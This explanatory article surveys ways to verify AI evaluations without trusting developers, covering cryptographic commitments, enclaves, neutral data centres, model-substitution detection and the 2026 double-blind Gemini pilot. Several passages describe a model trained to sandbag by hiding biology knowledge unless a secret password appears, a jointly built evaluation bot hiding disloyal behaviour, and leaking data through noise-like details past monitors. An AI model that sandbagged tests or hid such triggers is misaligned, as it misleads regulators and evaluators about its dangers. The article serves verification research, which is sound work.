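# Evaluating AI models without trusting the developer: shared data centres, inspectors with code access, and re-running workloads

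## What has to be trusted when an AI model is tested

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. Someone gives the model questions or tasks, scores the answers and reports a figure. AI companies publish these figures when they release a model, and governments have started to write evaluations into regulation. A high score on questions about making pathogens, for example, can be a reason to demand stronger safeguards or to hold the model back. The developer is the company or state that holds the model. The evaluator is the outside party that tests the model or checks the developer's figures. Governments, customers and the public rely on the result, usually without seeing the test.

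The developer's most valuable secret is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model to produce answers, which is called inference. The developer also guards the code that trains and runs the model, because it contains methods that rivals would like to have. The evaluator guards its test questions, because a developer that has seen them can train the model to answer them well, or to answer them badly if it wants a low score. People who want an honest result have to rely on these two parties, which have good reasons to hide things from each other.

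### Three requirements

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what a trustworthy test has to achieve. It considers a difficult case, in which the United States and China check each other's AI projects under a treaty.

- **Authenticity.** The model under test is the model in question, such as the one the developer deploys or the one that came out of a declared training run.
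- **Security.** Neither side's secrets leak: the developer keeps its weights and code, the evaluator its questions.
- **Effectiveness.** The test measures the property it is supposed to measure.

Scher and Thiergart regard authenticity and security as fairly narrow technical problems, close to solved in theory, though perhaps not on existing chips. They expect effectiveness to take long scientific work. In practice, authenticity and security conflict, because an evaluator who wants to be sure which model is running would like to inspect the weights and code, and that is the access a developer has most reason to refuse.

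In an invented example, a developer reports that its model answers 12% of 500 secret hazardous-biology questions correctly, when the true figure is 30%. The false report makes a model that ought to worry a regulator look fairly harmless. Chance cannot explain the gap. For a model with a true success rate *p*, the standard error of its score on *n* questions (the typical size of a random deviation) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 500, that is about two percentage points, and the report is 18 points off. Anyone who put the questions to the real model and scored the answers properly would notice at once, but it is hard to make sure that the questions go to the real model.

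### Commitments and enclaves

Two technical tools are relevant to that problem. The first is a cryptographic commitment, a short string that commits someone to a piece of data without revealing it. People usually make one with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. Under the widely used function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives a string beginning 185f8db3. Designers of hash functions aim to make it infeasible to find two files with the same string, or to recover a file from its string.

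Suppose a developer gives an evaluator the hash of its weights file in March and provides a weights file for testing in June. A machine that both sides trust hashes the June file. If someone has swapped the file or changed a single number in it, the hashes differ, and the evaluator learns this without seeing the weights. (Data that is easy to guess, such as one multiple-choice answer, needs a long random string added before hashing. Otherwise the other side could hash every possible answer until one matched.) But matching hashes prove only that the two files are the same. The March file may never have been the model that customers use, and the computer that produced the test answers may have been running something else.

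An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading its contents. It can also sign a statement identifying the code it is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest hashing the weights and code inside an enclave during the test and again in deployment, so that an outsider can compare the two. They note that the same comparison is possible without an enclave but easier to fake. They also doubt that the AI chips of 2024 would withstand an attack by a well-funded state, which is the main reason to consider arrangements that depend less on the chip.

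### Self-reported results

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to test its own model and publish the score. The weights stay with the developer, and no outsider needs access. Scher and Thiergart rate this as easy to do but say it provides very little confidence on its own, since both authenticity and effectiveness depend on the developer's word.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests, concluded that systematic over-estimation of scores by developers is rare. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a published score of 85.7% and scored 84.5% in Epoch's run. The largest excess of a published score over Epoch's was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the differences was statistically significant.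 However, Epoch's own results had standard errors of two to three points, so the comparison could have missed a score inflated by four or five points.

As he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he was speaking as an insider who had little part in the work. If his account is right, a spot check on one benchmark can find nothing wrong, because every score in a table may be accurate for some model even though no single model could have produced them all.

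A developer can also mislead by choosing which correct results to report. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond result, mainly to check that it had set the model up properly. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On the benchmarks that CAISI had chosen in advance, some of them secret, it performed more like one released eight months earlier. For example, DeepSeek's model scored 90% on GPQA Diamond and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI had built, they scored 44% and 60%.

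CAISI could do this because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The agency ran the model on cloud machines it chose, so it had little reason to doubt that it was testing the right model, and it didn't have to send its secret questions to DeepSeek. Most of the strongest models are closed, so no outsider can test them this way.

The result in the hazardous-biology example is harder to check than any of these. The questions are secret, so other researchers cannot repeat the test. The incentive is also reversed. Epoch looked for exaggerated scores in science and programming, where developers want to score high. A developer with a dangerous model would want a low score, and honest GPQA figures are weak evidence that it would report its biology score honestly. Fuller reporting would help somewhat. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent releases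 with STREAM, a checklist of what developers should disclose about such tests, which is meant to help outside experts spot poor methods. A developer could still complete every item on the checklist and falsely report a score of 12%.

### Testing over the developer's interface

The other common arrangement is for an outside evaluator to question the model through an API, an interface that lets software send text to the model and get its answers back, while the model stays on the developer's machines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators get only this "black-box" access, meaning they see the inputs and outputs but nothing in between. This suits the developer, which doesn't have to hand over its weights, more than it suits the evaluator.

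The evaluator cannot see which model is answering. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes this as a general problem for buyers of AI services. A provider may, deliberately or by accident, serve a different model from the one it names, such as one with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion. In the biology example, the developer could recognise the evaluator's account and route its questions to a weaker model. The evaluator would then measure 12% and confirm the false report under its own name.

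Researchers are working on ways to catch such swaps from the text alone. In the method of *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditor calculates how surprising each answer's wording is under the claimed model, measured in standard deviations from what is typical for that model. Harmless differences in settings, such as more randomness in the choice of words, shift the whole batch of answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain odd whatever randomness setting the auditor assumes. The experiments covered 143,955 responses from 26 honest services and seven that served substitute models. The honest services were running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, whose weights anyone can download. The auditor needs the claimed model's own word probabilities, which an outsider normally can't get for a closed model. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted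 LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), auditors of hosted models also tend to see only a fixed user interface, with no control over sampling or logging, and methods that depend on output alone work poorly against realistic substitution.

A score can also be attributed to the wrong model without any deceit. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, and 88% with far more computing, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper introducing the next edition of the puzzles, reports that o3-medium, a version later released to the public, scored 53% on the same set. These figures don't show how much of the difference came from the change of model and how much from the change in computing, but a reader who expected the released version to score 88% would have been badly wrong. Brundage and colleagues point out that even with identical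 weights, a new filter, tool or system prompt can change how the deployed system behaves.

As a partial remedy, Scher and Thiergart propose repeating the test on the public release and checking whether the scores agree. An evaluator using an ordinary customer account that the developer would not recognise might well catch a crude swap this way. The method is poorly suited to testing knowledge of hazardous biology, because a public product may refuse such questions, and a low score would then reflect the refusals rather than what the model knows. The evaluator needs a special version without the safeguards, and there is no public copy to compare it with.

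The evaluator's questions are also exposed, because they reach the developer's servers in readable form. For this reason, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the reasoning puzzles, calls the tasks it uses to test commercial models "semi-private". It requires developers to agree to retain no data and releases a new edition roughly every year, but acknowledges that tasks may leak over time. For the final scoring of its competitions, it keeps a separate, fully private set of 120 tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A company that values its reputation has some reason to keep a promise to delete the questions, but the evaluator cannot check whether it has done so.

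Black-box access also limits what a test can find. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare it to doing biology without a microscope and argue that evaluators should be able to examine the model's internal activity, which might reveal abilities that never appeared in the sampled answers. They distinguish several grades of access, up to full possession of the weights. An intermediate grade, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy it, seems especially useful here. Tlaie and Farrell list model theft and tampering among the dangers of deeper access over a network. Even with good access, evaluators have to elicit the model's best performance. OpenAI tells evaluators that a capability claim is only as strong as the elicitation behind it.

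Even evaluators with better access than most still take a lot on trust. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over an API. OpenAI gave it much more than customers get, including the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning text, and also answered METR's questionnaire in writing. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and it stated at the top of its published account that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. For the earlier GPT-5, METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Relying on such answers is sensible when the company is honest, but it offers little protection against a company willing to lie.

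### Careless companies, dishonest companies and states

How much this matters depends on whether the developer is careless or trying to deceive. A careless company might report a score of 12% because its scoring script marked correct answers wrong whenever the model wrote them as full sentences, or because its staff tested an old version. An outsider with API access and a better script would get 30%, and the company would probably cooperate with anyone who found the mistake.

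A dishonest company can route the evaluator to a weaker model, alter answers in its records, or train the model to do badly on the tests. It controls its own servers and decides what visitors see. But its employees may talk, and it probably buys the same chips as everyone else and could not easily redesign them. Brundage and colleagues base their four levels of audit on the difference between error and fraud. At the lowest level, which they estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000, auditors work for a few weeks or months and take the company's statements largely at face value. The next level costs $1 million or more and can expose negligence or the selective reporting of good results, but auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Only the top two levels address deliberate deception. They could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible as of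 January 2026.

A state with intelligence services can do everything a dishonest company can, and can also recruit insiders, tamper with chips before delivery and falsify the evaluator's instruments. Scher and Thiergart assume that such a state has physical access to the chips and may spend billions of dollars on cheating, and they want verification to make a violation cost at least a hundred times more. The evaluator may also be working for a state. An inspector sent to confirm the 12% could have instructions to steal the weights, and a developer who suspects this will offer less access, even if it has reported its figures honestly.

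### Three other arrangements

Scher and Thiergart describe three ways to test a model when secure chips are not available. The first is to use a mutually trusted data centre, which both sides believe will not leak their secrets or falsify results, though the evaluator must still confirm that the developer has brought the right model. The second is inspection with code access, in which the evaluator's inspectors enter the developer's premises or systems, read the software that runs the model, and watch the test or run it themselves. The third is partial re-running, in which the developer reports its results and the evaluator then repeats a random sample of the computation to check whether the answers match.

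## A neutral data centre that both sides build and guard

AI models can be tested in a data centre that both sides trust instead of on the developer's premises. In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues describe how rival states could build such a site, which they call a "neutral mutually verified data center". A third country or an international institution runs the site, both sides inspect and monitor it, and in normal operation nothing enters or leaves unless both agree. Its main purpose is to run tests on material that neither side will show the other.

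The design is a proposal, and its authors knew of no existing system that did everything they wanted. They planned for hard conditions, in which armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might also cover. A site that worked under those conditions could presumably also handle a commercial chatbot.

In the hazardous-biology example, the developer would bring its model, the evaluator would bring its 500 secret questions, and both would leave knowing whether the reported 12% was believable. The process would go roughly like this:

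1. The two sides agree on a location, build the data centre and inspect its equipment together.
2. The developer's own data centre produces cryptographic commitments to the model while it trains or runs it.
3. The developer sends an encrypted copy of the model to the neutral site.
4. Machines at the site check the copy against the commitments and put the evaluator's questions to it.
5. Both sides receive a verdict, and the site deletes the model and the questions.

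### Choosing a location

States tend to trust machines on their own soil more than those elsewhere. The country that hosts the site can control which people and equipment reach the building, and it can listen for signals from it. It can also seize the building by force, whatever the agreement says. The evaluator would worry about stolen questions and rigged results if the site were in the developer's country, while the developer would worry about theft of its weights if the site were in the evaluator's country.

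Harack and colleagues think a country not strongly aligned with either side is probably among the best places for the data centre, with both sides still sharing physical control of the building. They also suggest several sites in different countries, so that no host could win concessions by threatening to close one. They leave the remaining decisions about location to negotiators, and expect location to be a key part of any deal.

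Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every data storage device in the building, which would protect the secrets if soldiers raided it. But a developer that expected a bad verdict could then destroy the evidence and claim that it had feared a raid, so an agreement would need a rule for what happens next. The obvious rule seems to be to repeat the test at another site.

### Inspecting the equipment together

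Before the site opens, engineers from both sides confirm that the building matches its plans, that every machine is the one on the list, and that the cables go where they should. After that, cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors monitor the site for tampering. Inspectors return when a part needs replacing, when one side raises a suspicion, and at random times. AI chips fail fairly often, so replacing parts could require frequent visits.

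The sensors have to detect tampering without revealing the computation. For example, someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can extract data from it, even when the chip's security features are on. Readings averaged over a longer period don't carry the same risk.

Whichever side inspects a machine last could tamper with it after the other side has finished checking. Harack and colleagues propose a shared workshop where both sides examine equipment at the same time. Alternatively, the two sides could keep testing the machine in a random order, without knowing which test will be the last, so that whoever tampered with it would risk the other side testing it again. This is practical only if the tests are quick and cheap.

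### The British and Norwegian warhead detector

Nuclear arms control has a precedent for an instrument that both sides build. In 2007, nuclear-armed Britain and non-nuclear Norway began joint research on how inspectors could verify the dismantling of a warhead without learning how it works. A gamma-ray detector can recognise the plutonium inside a closed container, but its full readings would reveal design secrets. British and Norwegian scientists therefore built an "information barrier", a detector whose electronics compare the readings with agreed criteria and show the inspector only a green or red light. The two countries swapped roles for an exercise in Norway in 2009, with Norway playing the nuclear power and a radioactive cobalt source standing in for the warhead.

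Each side has to believe that the other hasn't rigged the box. One way to check is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector pick at random which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. Suppose there are ten boxes, the inspector uses one and dismantles three, and dismantling always exposes a rigged box. The host's best plan is to rig two. The chance that the inspector uses a rigged box and fails to find the other is 2/10 × 2/3, or about 13%, while the chance that the inspector finds at least one rigged box is 53%. A host that cares about its reputation would probably not take that risk. The host can also check randomly chosen boxes for stored readings that the inspector could recover later.

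A data centre is much harder to check than a detector in a box. The detector measures one physical property with fairly simple electronics, and both countries could understand every part of it. An AI data centre may depend on chips that neither side made.

### Hidden flaws in chips

A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to Harack and colleagues, there is no known way to image them all without destroying the chip, and no known way to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors can destroy a random sample, but they then have to trust the remaining chips.

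Inspecting a random sample of chips is less likely to expose a cheat who has to alter only a few. At a site with 1,000 chips, examining 30 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip if the attack requires 100 of them, but only a 3% chance if it requires one. These figures assume that inspectors can always recognise an altered chip once they have taken it apart, which is uncertain. One may well be enough, because a single altered part inside the secure area could give an intruder access to large amounts of unencrypted data. Harack and colleagues accept that inspecting finished chips can't guard against such an attack.

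The two sides could reduce the risk of tampering in several ways, though none would remove it. They could follow the chips from the factory to the data centre. They could jointly manufacture the parts that guard the site, using older and simpler technology that inspectors can examine, although such parts would be slower. They could also set up several independent checks, so that a cheat has to get past all of them. If the checks are truly independent, someone with a 20% chance of getting past one and a 5% chance of getting past another has a 1% chance of getting past both. An intelligence service that had both altered a chip and recruited a guard would have far better odds, because the checks would no longer be independent.

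The design also relies on enclaves to hide each side's data from the other inside the machines, and enclaves have a poor security record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Intel's own count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across Intel's and AMD's enclave technologies. Guarding the building helps because many attacks require physical access to the machine, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that was in the chip when it arrived. Harack and colleagues say the main technical barriers to such a site are security problems with no publicly known robust solution. They think no civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces.

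### Delivery of the wrong model

Scher and Thiergart warn that even a perfectly secure site could test the wrong model. If a developer falsely reported that its model scores 12% and then delivered a weaker model that does score 12%, the test would confirm the false report.

The British and Norwegian researchers had a similar difficulty, because a green lamp could not show that the container held the warhead its owner had promised to dismantle. They used tags and seals to follow the container from place to place. Harack and colleagues use cryptographic commitments for the same purpose. While the developer's data centre trains or runs the model, enclaves or special network hardware there produce commitments to the weights, code and data. Both sides receive these commitments at the time. After the encrypted model reaches the neutral site, the machines there decrypt it, recalculate the commitments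 and compare them with the originals. The commitments can use several hash functions at once, so that a forger would have to defeat each of them.

This would catch a developer that swapped the file on the way. But the commitments are only as trustworthy as the equipment that makes them, so both sides also have to inspect and monitor the developer's data centre. Even with a neutral site, foreign inspectors still have to visit the developer's premises in this design, though they look at machines and wiring and don't need to read the weights or the code.

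The commitments also cover only the machines that both sides have inspected. A developer could run a weak model on those machines, commit to it truthfully, and keep a strong one in an undeclared building. Harack and colleagues would look for secret data centres by other means, such as satellite images, intelligence work and chip tracking.

The paper also considers moving some of the developer's ordinary AI work to the neutral site. A model trained and used there would never have to be moved, and the tests could run on neighbouring machines. The developer would risk losing those machines if the agreement collapsed. The paper counts this as an advantage because it makes leaving the agreement expensive, but a developer might disagree.

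The developer could still get past all of these checks by training the real model to hide its knowledge of biology unless a question contains a secret password. The commitments would match, the model would be the deployed one, and it would still score 12%. Harack and colleagues suggest inspecting the training code, or using it to train models on known data to see whether it produces more capable models than the developer admits. They are unsure whether even skilled people with full access would catch a well-hidden password. This kind of sandbagging is a problem for every arrangement that relies on test scores, and a neutral data centre helps little beyond allowing a longer and more thorough search.

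### Encryption under two keys

No one should be able to read the model on its way to the site. In the simplest version, couriers carry the encrypted file and the decryption keys separately. The sender can also encrypt each key so that only one chosen machine at the site can decrypt it.

Harack and colleagues describe a stronger version for newly trained models. Hardware in the developer's data centre encrypts the model as it leaves the training machines, using one key from the developer and one from the evaluator, so neither can decrypt it alone. Real encryption is far more complex, but a simple example shows why both keys are needed. If the secret is the digit 7, the developer's key is 5 and the evaluator's key is 8, the hardware adds the three numbers and keeps only the last digit of the total, 20, so the encrypted secret is 0. Someone who has the 0 and the developer's 5 still can't work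 out the secret, because every possible value of the other key gives a different answer. A machine with both keys can reverse the sum and get 7.

Only the neutral site receives both keys. It decrypts the model and runs the tests. If the model passes, the evaluator gives its key to the developer, which can then decrypt its own copy. The evaluator never gets the developer's key, so it can't read the weights.

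The evaluator can hold back its key while it asks about odd results. Until it releases the key, the developer can't use a model that may have cost a fortune to train, so the developer has a strong reason to cooperate quickly. The evaluator could also abuse this power, for instance by inventing doubts to delay a rival. If the two sides fell out completely, the developer would have to train the model again.

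For a model already in use, the second key gives the evaluator no such leverage, because the developer has a readable copy elsewhere. Two keys are still useful at the site, where gateway machines can refuse any incoming file that isn't encrypted under both keys and can encrypt everything that leaves in the same way. Neither side could then read a stolen copy alone. A neutral party could hold a third key.

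### The test and its verdict

Before the test starts, both sides can read the program that runs it. The weights and the questions stay hidden, but commitments let each side check that the other hasn't changed its files since they agreed on the test. The program puts the questions to the model, scores the answers and releases as little information as possible.

In the biology example, the data centre might report only whether the score was below 20%. A model whose true rate is 30% would almost never score that low by chance, so the evaluator would learn that the reported 12% was false without learning the real figure. This check could miss smaller understatements, since a model with a true rate of 17% would very probably pass too.

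Baker and colleagues point out that a developer can worry less about hidden test questions if the only output is "pass" or "fail", because so little information can leak. They would also let the evaluator's tests run the model but not read individual weights.

The same caution applies to everything else that leaves the building. Harack and colleagues warn that someone could hide data in details that look like noise, such as the last digits of a timestamp. If a site sent a million messages a day with one stolen bit hidden in each, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take about 22,000 years to leak. The evaluator's 500 questions, at 100 words each, come to roughly 2.4 million bits of plain text and would leak in under three days. Limiting outgoing data is therefore a much easier way to protect weights than to protect questions.

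Short verdicts can still reveal secrets. Twenty pass-or-fail answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so an evaluator allowed to run many tests can learn a good deal. Even one answer can reveal too much if the question is well chosen. Harack and colleagues give the example of an evaluator that secretly tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, where a "no" would reveal a weakness in the other side's defences.

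The developer may refuse any test, but it can't judge questions that it isn't allowed to read. If the evaluator shows it the questions, it can prepare for them. The paper calls this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem and doesn't claim to have solved it. Its most interesting suggestion is to use commitments again. The evaluator first commits to its questions, and the developer then reveals a program that searches them for forbidden subjects, such as military equipment. The evaluator can no longer change the questions, so it must either allow the search or refuse a request that looks reasonable to everyone else. Each program surprises the evaluator only once, so the developer would have to keep writing new ones. Experts from neutral countries could also read the questions, which is simpler but means that more people know them.

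The scheme has trouble with tests that give the model internet access, because the model could then carry information into or out of the data centre. A list of biology questions needs no such access, but to test whether an AI agent can break into real websites, the data centre would need to contain a convincing imitation of the outside world.

### Human assessors

An automatic test finds only what its designers thought to look for, whereas a person might notice that the model stops halfway through its answers whenever it is asked about viruses, and ask why. Harack and colleagues would use human assessors while automatic tests are still immature, and later as a last resort when a result looks wrong or one side disputes it. They doubt that people would add much to the inspection of something as large as a set of weights, but people are more useful with small objects, such as a written plan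 for how the developer will use the model.

The site can wipe a computer's memory and let both sides check that it has done so, but an assessor who has seen a secret training method will still remember it after leaving. A memorised 100-word description would contain more information than several thousand pass-or-fail verdicts. Nobody could memorise the weights, so the main risk is that methods and test questions leak.

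The proposed controls begin inside the building. The developer agrees in advance to what each assessor may see. For every judgment, the assessor sends both sides a single bit indicating whether the material complies with the rules. The proposal leaves open how the assessor sends the bit, which could be as simple as a flag visible from far outside.

Other controls would continue after the assessors finish their work. A moderate one would ban them from working for any government or major AI company for some years. The most extreme would have them live and work for years in places cut off from the outside world. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases and would reserve it for disputes that might otherwise destroy an important agreement. To make the isolation more bearable, assessors could see the most sensitive material early in their term, then do useful but less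 sensitive work while the secrets they had learned became outdated.

These measures protect better against leaks than against false reports. A bribed or threatened assessor can send the wrong bit, and nobody outside can tell, because they don't see the evidence or the reasoning. The neutral assessors and multiple independent sites suggested in the paper would help somewhat. Another easy precaution would be to have three people judge the same material separately, since a cheat would then have to corrupt two of them to change the majority.

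### Monitoring an air-gapped site

Cutting the site off from all outside networks, known as air-gapping, would protect it from remote hackers. Harack and colleagues consider this for tests that are extremely secret and not urgent. Air-gapping takes more than disconnecting network cables, because radio signals, sound and people can also carry information out.

Cutting the site off completely also makes it harder to monitor. Each side wants constant proof that nobody is tampering with the machines, and that proof has to leave the building. If the cameras can't send pictures out, someone inside has to watch them, and someone else has to watch that person. The paper raises this problem but doesn't resolve it, though it mentions that the monitoring staff and their tools might be sealed in too. A site with a few wires to the outside is easier to check, because the two sides can agree which signals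 may leave and control those closely. The wires give hackers a way in, but a connected site still looks like the better choice for most purposes.

### Smaller clusters and an automatic evaluator

Baker and colleagues propose a more modest option called trusted clusters, which are small groups of computers that both sides can physically secure. These would mainly check records from the developer's much larger data centres, for example by confirming that a reported computation gives the reported result. Because the AI work runs on other machines, the clusters can use chips chosen for security, even if those chips are slow.

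A small cluster has fewer parts to inspect and is cheaper to replace when someone finds a flaw, but it may struggle with a very large model or a long series of tests. It seems sufficient for a single biology test, provided the model fits. The Oxford design can expand to house a lot of ordinary AI work, though every added machine also needs guarding. Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things that someone still has to build before this kind of checking is possible.

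Scher and Thiergart propose a different replacement for the human assessors, an AI system called an "Evaluations Bot" that the two countries would build jointly. A good tester tries many ways of asking, and may train the model further to bring out abilities that it doesn't show at first. This takes deep access and room for judgment, which a state may not want to give a foreign expert. The bot would do this work inside a mutually trusted data centre and report only the result, and it could then be deleted.

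Both countries would help build the bot, so that each could be confident that it was competent and had no hidden instructions to leak secrets. That confidence may be hard to achieve, because if a developer can hide a model's knowledge of biology behind a password, one of the partners could hide disloyal behaviour in the bot the same way. Scher and Thiergart warn that AI systems capable enough for such work may not be trustworthy, and that they would have to resist text written to manipulate them. The model under test would be well placed to produce such text. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to four years for AI systems that do confidential work in general, a broader category that includes the bot.

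### How soon a site could exist

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that a mutually trusted data centre would take one to six years to develop, and rated its feasibility as medium. The range is wide because it is unclear how much the site would depend on more secure chips, which could take a long time to develop. Simpler measures, such as tight limits on outgoing data and staff who live on site with little outside contact, could be ready much sooner if governments were willing to accept them.

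Harack and colleagues think construction could begin at once, and that discovering such a site is impossible would also be useful. They note that the equipment for checking Soviet missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took years to develop, and that work began well before anyone signed. Britain and Norway also did their research without a treaty in place. Two governments could build a small test site and attack it without waiting for a treaty, using a model that neither minded losing.

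The United States and China have only begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Neither meeting led to a public agreement on a verification site.

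## The 2026 test of a Gemini model with weights and questions both kept secret

A neutral data centre would take years to build and guard. Enclaves allow a secret test to run on an ordinary commercial server, if both sides trust the chips. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its models this way. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' questions.

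AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, and later Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that Google had been selling for about a year. Google presented the pilot mainly as a way to keep test questions out of training data, where they would inflate later scores.

### Attestation

Anyone who rents a computer has to trust its owner, who could read the customer's data, or run a different program and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, explains how an enclave guards against both.

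The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private key for signing statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. The computer's owner can copy the memory but should get only scrambled data.

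To show which program is running, the machine hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the application. The chip signs the list of hashes, and this signed list is the attestation. Before sending secrets to the enclave, the sender checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the hashes match the software they expect, and that the list includes a random number they have just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The list also includes a public key made inside the enclave. The sender encrypts the data with that key, and only that enclave can decrypt it.

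A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. An evaluator can then compile the code itself or rely on someone it trusts to do so. The lowest layers, such as the processor's firmware, are closed-source, so everyone has to trust Intel or AMD for those.

Even a genuine attestation doesn't prove the software is safe. If the machine allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in and change the program after the chip has signed the hashes. So both sides need to know what the software does before they send it anything.

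### Mutual code approval

Trask and colleagues illustrate the simplest case with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes both. Each millionaire reads the program, checks the attestation and sends in their balance.

A model test is harder, because the code may be secret as well as the data. The developer's code for running the model can reveal how the model is built, and the evaluator's code can reveal how it scores answers. PySyft, free software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the exchange. With PySyft, the biology test would go like this:

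1. The developer or the evaluator rents a server and starts an enclave on it. Whoever does this can switch the enclave off, but gains no other privilege.
2. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side supplies a dummy, such as a fake model or invented questions, for the other to write code against.
4. The developer uploads its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads its 500 questions and its scoring code.
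5. Each side reads the other's code, with any secret passages blacked out, and approves or rejects it.
6. After both approvals, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side the two have agreed should get it. The enclave then shuts down.

Blacked-out code could copy the evaluator's questions and send them to the developer. To prevent this, the enclave checks that the blacked-out code uses only operations from an approved list. AI code consists largely of standard mathematical operations from public libraries, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and none of these can send data over a network. The evaluator can't see how the developer combined the operations, but it knows no combination of them can send its questions out.

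This protects the questions better than the result. Hidden code could still weaken the model's answers to questions that mention viruses, using only additions and multiplications. An evaluator worried that a result of 12% is false would have to read the code that the developer most wants to hide, or find another way to show that the code runs the model normally.

### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined first tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, neither side risked real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's confidential tests. The server belonged to Microsoft, so neither the developer nor the evaluator controlled it.

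The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on the computation and approving it, and some asked for a simpler sign that all was well, like the padlock in a web browser. The outside researcher could also see the model's full architecture. That did no harm with GPT-2, but a company would object to revealing the architecture of its own model.

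### The Gemini pilot

In the 2026 pilot, the model's weights and the test questions were real secrets. AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI used prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. These prompts were meant to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

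The model ran on a Google Cloud server with an Intel processor and a single NVIDIA H100 AI chip, both with their enclave features switched on. AVERI encrypted the prompts beforehand, and its staff judged the answers after decrypting them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

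The test let Gemini's answers leave the enclave, whereas the proposal for the neutral data centre would release only a single pass or fail. Releasing the answers seems sensible, because an ordinary customer can also collect them, so a batch reveals little about the weights. A person reading them might also notice that the model behaves strangely on one subject. For dangerous biology, however, both sides might prefer that full answers never leave the enclave.

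The technical report doesn't give scores, the number of prompts or running costs, so readers can't use it to judge how safe the model is. Even a good score would have been weak evidence, because MLCommons warns that performing well on AILuminate means only that the test has found no critical weakness. The pilot mainly showed that two organisations were willing to put a commercial model and an unpublished benchmark into the same machine. The participants wrote the report themselves, and half of its thirty authors list Google as an affiliation.

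Trask and colleagues found that computing was no longer the main obstacle. Legal agreements and code review took more effort, much as they had in 2024. The first test between any two organisations will therefore probably always be slow, but the same lawyers and engineers could reuse most of the work for the next model.

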